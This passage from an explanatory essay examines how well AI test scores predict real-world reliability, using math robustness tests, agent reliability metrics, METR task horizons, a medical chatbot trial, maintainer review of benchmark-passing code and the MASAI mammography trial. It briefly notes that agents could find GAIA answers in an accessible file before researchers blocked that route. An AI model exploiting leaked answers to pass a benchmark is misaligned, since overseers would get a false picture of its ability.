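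Ambiguity doesn't explain all of Apple's results either. Liam's problem is about what he should pay now, and last year's prices don't affect that. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored such a clause. A model that had used the clause only because it assumed every detail mattered should have learned from these to ignore the next one, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These are small, old models. To settle the question for strong models, researchers would have to give the same problems to people and count how often they subtract the smaller kiwis.

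### What became of Mitchell's examples

Mitchell's examples in 2018 included programs that answered questions about a text but were misled by irrelevant passages. The audited clauses are a close modern equivalent, and strong models now mostly ignore them, at least on school problems.

Her game-playing programs failed when researchers moved the paddle. The closest recent evidence is LIBERO-Pro2.0, in which robot programs also did much worse after such changes. These are different programs doing different work, so the comparison shows only that this type of failure still exists. Stickers that disguise a stop sign differ because they are deliberate attacks. A defence that works against old stickers may not work against new ones that an attacker designs afterwards.

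The examples of the bareheaded man and the pig in the pen are each a single sentence. If a program translated the pig sentence correctly today, that would be weak evidence that it had learned what fits into a pen. The sentence has been in print since 2018 and may well be in the training data, so the program might have learned only how to translate that sentence.

Famous failures also have the same problem as ImageNet-A when used as tests, because people picked them after a program failed on them. Suppose a translation program makes random mistakes on 10% of sentences. A critic tries 200 sentences and publishes the 20 failures. If someone runs the program on those 20 again, it will get about 18 right, although nobody has improved it. If the developers then train it on all 20, it will get every one right but may still fail on 10% of other sentences.

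A fair comparison needs new sentences of the same kind, chosen before anyone has seen a model's answers. In a similar comparison that Mitchell describes in The Yale Review, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

Templates make it easy to produce new items, but they don't solve the problem permanently. Apple published its templates, so a developer can now train a model on thousands of variants. Changing the numbers would then no longer test whether the model can handle a problem with an unfamiliar structure.

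### Agents that get the same task again

School problems have one short answer. An agent has to take many steps, and a small misunderstanding at the start can affect all the later ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured how 15 models cope with this, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. They used twelve measures:

| Part of reliability | What the team measured |
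|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change and when the instruction has new wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
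| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The agents worked on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also worked on 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. A wrong answer key can make a good agent fail on every attempt, which lowers both its average and its pass^k.

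If p is the share of an agent's five runs at a task that succeed, the consistency of its results on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and it falls toward 0 as the split between successes and failures gets closer to even. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The final version corrects this, so the preprint's figures are out of date.

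Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the corrected averages. They also allow an estimate of pass^2, the share of tasks completed in both of two attempts. Multiplying out the formula gives

average of p² = average of p − (1 − consistency) / 4.

The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of its tasks and had a consistency of 0.85, so the average of p² is 76%. After a correction for having only five runs, pass^2 is about 75%. Two other agents both completed about half of their tasks, but their consistency was 0.55 and 0.67, which gives a pass^2 of 36% and 40%. (These calculations assume that the published averages for accuracy and consistency weight the tasks in the same way.)

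A consistent agent can still be inaccurate. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but had a consistency of 0.80, because it failed most of them every time. The team also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggested that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, but leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

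How far reliability seems to lag behind accuracy depends on the scale. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even weak agents get high reliability scores, since they keep most of their accuracy when a tool fails. The lag remains but is much smaller when both measures are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The most reliable agent's shortfall in reliability is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's, and it has 70% fewer failures.

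On the other hand, part of the reliability score rises automatically with accuracy. The team measures predictability as

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score exactly equal to its accuracy. It can therefore become more "predictable" just by solving more tasks, without learning anything about its own limits.

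Newer models' stated confidence matches their success rate better than older models' did. But an agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence would match perfectly without helping users tell which results to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did only modestly better. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones. Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Another AI model judged whether rules were broken, so these results may include its mistakes.

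Rewording is the most direct test of the broad-data view. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions of the instruction with the same meaning. The tracker's three most accurate agents kept 88% of their accuracy on the reworded instructions, and so did the three least accurate. The agents in between kept 76% to 96%. Rabanser and colleagues see modest improvements in the latest models, but more accurate agents aren't necessarily less sensitive to wording.

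The type of task also matters. On τ-bench, most of the leading models handled new wording well, but on GAIA several lost a lot of accuracy. An airline agent can take only a few kinds of action, so it often makes the same booking change even if it slightly misreads the request. An agent with the whole web to search may start a different search and never correct it. If this explanation is right, a test with few possible actions will make agents look more robust than they are in open-ended work.

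The study has some weaknesses. It used only one harness per benchmark, and its 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in an accessible file or on websites that host the benchmark. Before the final runs, the team blocked the routes it had found. It also minimized randomness where a model allowed this, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

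### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. On the older version of METR's task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

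The two figures determine the whole curve. If H is the 50% horizon, L the length of a task and p the predicted success rate, then

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b × log₂(H / L).

At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which is 3.4 doublings, so b is about 0.41. Halving the task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 92% on five-minute tasks. For 99% success, the task would have to take a person less than seven seconds, but the curve isn't reliable that far from the two points.

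The 80% horizon does not measure consistency. Claude Opus 4.5 could have the same 27-minute horizon whether it completed any given 27-minute task in four out of five attempts or always completed four fifths of such tasks and never completed the rest. Tasks of the same length are not equally difficult. Half an hour may go into routine typing or into finding an obscure fault, and the second may be far harder for a model.

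A simple model separates the two causes. Let the difficulty of tasks of equal length vary with a standard deviation of σ, and let luck between attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of τ, both measured in doublings of task length. If both follow a bell curve, then

success rate = Φ[log₂(H / L) / √(σ² + τ²)].

This has the same form as Recht and colleagues' model of image tests. The success rate reaches 80% when the expression in square brackets is 0.84, so √(σ² + τ²) must be about 4.1 doublings. The horizons determine only this total, not σ and τ separately. If σ were 4 and τ were 0.9, nearly all of the gap would come from differences between tasks, but if the values were swapped, nearly all of it would come from luck. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at the same tasks.

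A growing gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become less reliable. If a new model starts to complete some eight-hour tasks and does as well as before on short ones, its 50% horizon rises while its 80% horizon can stay the same. That progress makes little difference to someone who wants to hand over half-hour tasks without checking them.

### Gaps that the tests can no longer show

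METR's method requires tasks that the model usually fails. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks in the suite, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the tested range, and the estimate of that length depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

School mathematics has the same problem, since GPT-4o lost 0.1 points with new numbers in 2024 and a better model has almost nothing left to gain on that test. On Princeton's tracker, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. The gap has nearly closed for these faults, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that their changes cover only part of what agents encounter in use. For instance, they did not move an agent's database to a new structure. They recommend benchmarks that generate such changes automatically.

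Models still differ in how well they handle reworded or repeated tasks, and these gaps have narrowed much less than accuracy alone would suggest. An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 11% on tasks of the same kind.

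## Do test scores predict results in use?

A robustness test changes a system's inputs, but results in use also depend on what people decide to tell the system and what they do with its answers. Comparing one system's results on the same task in a test and in use shows most clearly how much these decisions matter.

### Chatbots and the public

Language models now pass medical licensing exams, and about one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models help people make better decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four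 other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have seen them in training.

In autumn 2024, 1,298 adults in Britain each worked through one or two scenarios. Researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever sources they would use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

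The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

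Participants left out some of the information the models needed. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began with only part of it, and 7 of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

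Participants also left relevant suggestions out of their answers. Even if every right answer came from the chatbot, participants adopted a relevant suggestion in only about half of the conversations that contained one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring makes this loss look somewhat larger than it was, because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer and participants listed fewer conditions than the chatbots suggested.

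Two common kinds of test did not predict these results. The team gave the models 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the participants using it scored below 20%. The team also had GPT-4o play the patient, much as a language model plays the customer in τ-bench. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related.

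All three models date from 2024, and Bean, Payne and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would help people more. More medical knowledge would do little to help a model name conditions, since the old models, working alone, already named a relevant one in 95% of cases. If a new chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and people still adopted it half the time, they would succeed in about 50% of cases, hardly more than the control group. A new model could do better by asking about missing symptoms, as doctors do, or by making its main recommendation clearer. The old models had more room to improve at choosing a course of action, which they got right only 56.3% of the time when working alone.

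The participants also weren't ill. A person with a real headache can answer a question that the scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to weigh the advice calmly. The trial shows that a model's own score can greatly overstate what its users achieve, but the gap may be larger or smaller for real patients.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers propose changes to a shared project as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks use automatic tests instead of a maintainer's review. Maintainers also consider whether the code is readable, fits the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program intact.

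In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers examined 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged as is.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, whereas human programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks. Because the sample is tiny, finding no mergeable solutions among the four is compatible with a true share as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for an agent with a clean record.

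METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, without being told who or what had written them. METR also included 47 of the original human solutions. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad.

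METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The adjustment is exact only if maintainers accept 68% of good solutions and no bad ones. Suppose they accept 34% of a model's solutions. Then 34/68, or 50%, are good. If they also accept 10% of the bad ones, the share q of good solutions follows from

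0.34 = 0.68 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q),

which gives q = 41%. The adjusted rates may therefore be too favourable to the models. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which was another advantage for the models.

Other features of the study put the models at a disadvantage. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

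Maintainers rejected solutions mainly for poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to solve the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing solutions did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

METR also converted both kinds of result into 50% horizons:

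| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. The tasks cover only a narrow range of lengths, so METR considers the individual horizons unstable and trusts only the large overall difference. METR is also unsure whether maintainers' acceptance rates are rising more slowly than test scores, because this result nearly disappears when it counts only the leading model at each date.

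The gap also differed between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so no single correction would convert a SWE-bench score into an acceptance rate.

The benchmark's tests also reject some correct solutions, so maintainers might have accepted some that failed. METR had assumed they would accept none. When the maintainers looked at 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, they found a valid solution for only one problem. This small sample was not random, but correcting for it hardly changed the result.

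The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, and METR notes that more recent ones might do better.

A fix can also fall short after a maintainer approves it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that real projects merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which analyzed 1,210 merged fixes by agents, likewise concludes that merging does not reliably reflect code quality.

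These problems may not be unique to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people in the same projects, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. But people choose which tasks to give an agent, so such comparisons may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

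In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that open-source programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could complete 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, on their own. METR thinks the time needed to bring AI-written code up to a project's standards may explain part of this result.

### AI in breast screening

Many Swedish women between 40 and 74 have regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI.

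The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what the screening found:

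| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. False positives, women who were recalled but did not have cancer, were almost equally common in both groups.

Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.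 Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers as 82 and 93 cases. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence limits of the ratio are approximately

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)),

or 0.65 and 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to regard AI screening as no worse than the usual method if the upper limit stayed below 1.20, which it did. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a ratio of 1 also lies within the limits. If the true ratio is 0.88, it would have taken more than five times as many women to rule out 1.

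Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

This difference was statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 must be cancers that would have appeared more than two years later or not at all. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and earlier treatment may well have helped many of the women who had them. These numbers are not enough to tell how many, and the trial did not measure whether AI screening prevents deaths.

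A benchmark of stored mammograms could have measured how well the AI separates known cancers from healthy tissue, but not whether a radiologist reading alone becomes careless after a low score or recalls too many women after a high one. This is a real concern. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. The MASAI trial tested the AI, the radiologists and the reading rules together, with the women and equipment of an actual screening programme.

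Its result applies to that combination. In a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, for example, there is no second reading for the AI to eliminate. But another Swedish study suggests that the success did not depend on one exact procedure. A team at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and got results on par with those of two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

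### Checks before and after release

Most organisations can't run a trial with 100,000 people before they adopt a system, but they can check it in steps, each of which reveals different faults.

In local validation, an organisation runs the system on its own past cases and compares the answers with what happened. This can expose an unsuitable threshold, as with the sepsis alarm, before anyone relies on it. The number of cases with the condition matters most. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

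0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 246

patients who have the condition. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, that takes about 6,000 hospital stays. If seven women in 1,000 have breast cancer, it takes about 35,000 mammograms, more than a single clinic may have.

Past cases may also be cleaner than new ones, because staff have since corrected records and discarded bad images. An organisation can therefore run the system silently, so that it processes new cases as they arrive but nobody sees its output. The sepsis model was tested this way at Tufts. Because staff act as usual, the system cannot influence the outcomes it predicts, and the organisation can compare the system's output with current practice on the same cases. Silent running also reveals slow connections and missing data. But it cannot show how people respond to the output, so it would not have revealed that the Oxford participants failed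 to adopt good suggestions.

The next step is to release the system to a few users or sites and expand only if the results are acceptable. If the organisation picks the first sites at random, the others can serve as a control group. Small releases mainly guard against common faults, since rare ones may not appear in a few hundred cases.

The MASAI trial reported its results in stages. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published a planned safety analysis before the main outcome was known, and the trial continued on that basis. The full numbers of detected cancers followed in 2025. The main result, on interval cancers, came in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman took part. By the time such a result arrives, the manufacturer may have released a new version of the software, and the organisation then has to judge whether the old evidence still applies.

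The same delay makes it hard to monitor a system for drift, a gradual change in its inputs or accuracy. At the trial's pace, a programme would screen more than 60,000 further women with AI before it had two years of follow-up on the women it screened today. Even then, a moderate decline in accuracy could easily go unnoticed, because chance alone shifts an expected count of 82 interval cancers by about 9 either way, and a true increase of 20% would add only 16 cases.

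Until the outcomes are known, a screening programme can watch signals that are available sooner, such as the share of mammograms with the highest score, the recall rate and the number of cancers found. A sudden rise in high scores after a clinic installs a new machine deserves attention within days. But these signals measure accuracy only indirectly. The distribution of scores can stay the same while the system becomes less accurate, and fewer detected cancers may mean that fewer women have cancer.

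Data from use can also mislead because people act on the system's output. If a nurse responds to an alarm and prevents the illness, the alarm may look false in the record. Organisations also change what they record. Lin and colleagues note that California has replaced its rules for reporting on self-driving cars with broader ones, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A monitoring programme needs fixed definitions and a count of how often the system was used.

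### When scores carried over

Test results have best predicted results in use when both involved the same kind of input, decision and definition of success. For example, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about as well in four health systems as its developer had reported, although each health system needed its own threshold. Google's eye screening model matched specialists in a later study of Thai patients, which tested how well it identified images showing disease rather than how a busy clinic would run.

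Test scores predicted results much less accurately when people had to complete the task. A licensing exam gives the model all the relevant symptoms and ends once it answers, whereas a patient has to supply the symptoms and act on the answer. In software, the tests checked what the code did, but the maintainers also cared how the programmer had written it. Someone who listed the steps between a model's output and the result a user wants could have foreseen both gaps, but not their size.

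These studies don't support a general estimate of how far performance in use falls below test scores. Even within the Oxford trial, the gap was more than 60 points for naming conditions but only about 12 for choosing a course of action. The studies also differ in the models' age and instructions, the users' skill and the help the comparison group had.

The choice of systems to study also biases the results. In an invented example, ten clinics try a system that is right in 85% of cases at six of them and in 65% at the other four. If the four abandon it after a pilot, a later survey of users will show an accuracy of 85%. A researcher who investigates complaints may visit only the four and find 65%. Neither figure matches the average over all ten clinics, which is 77%.
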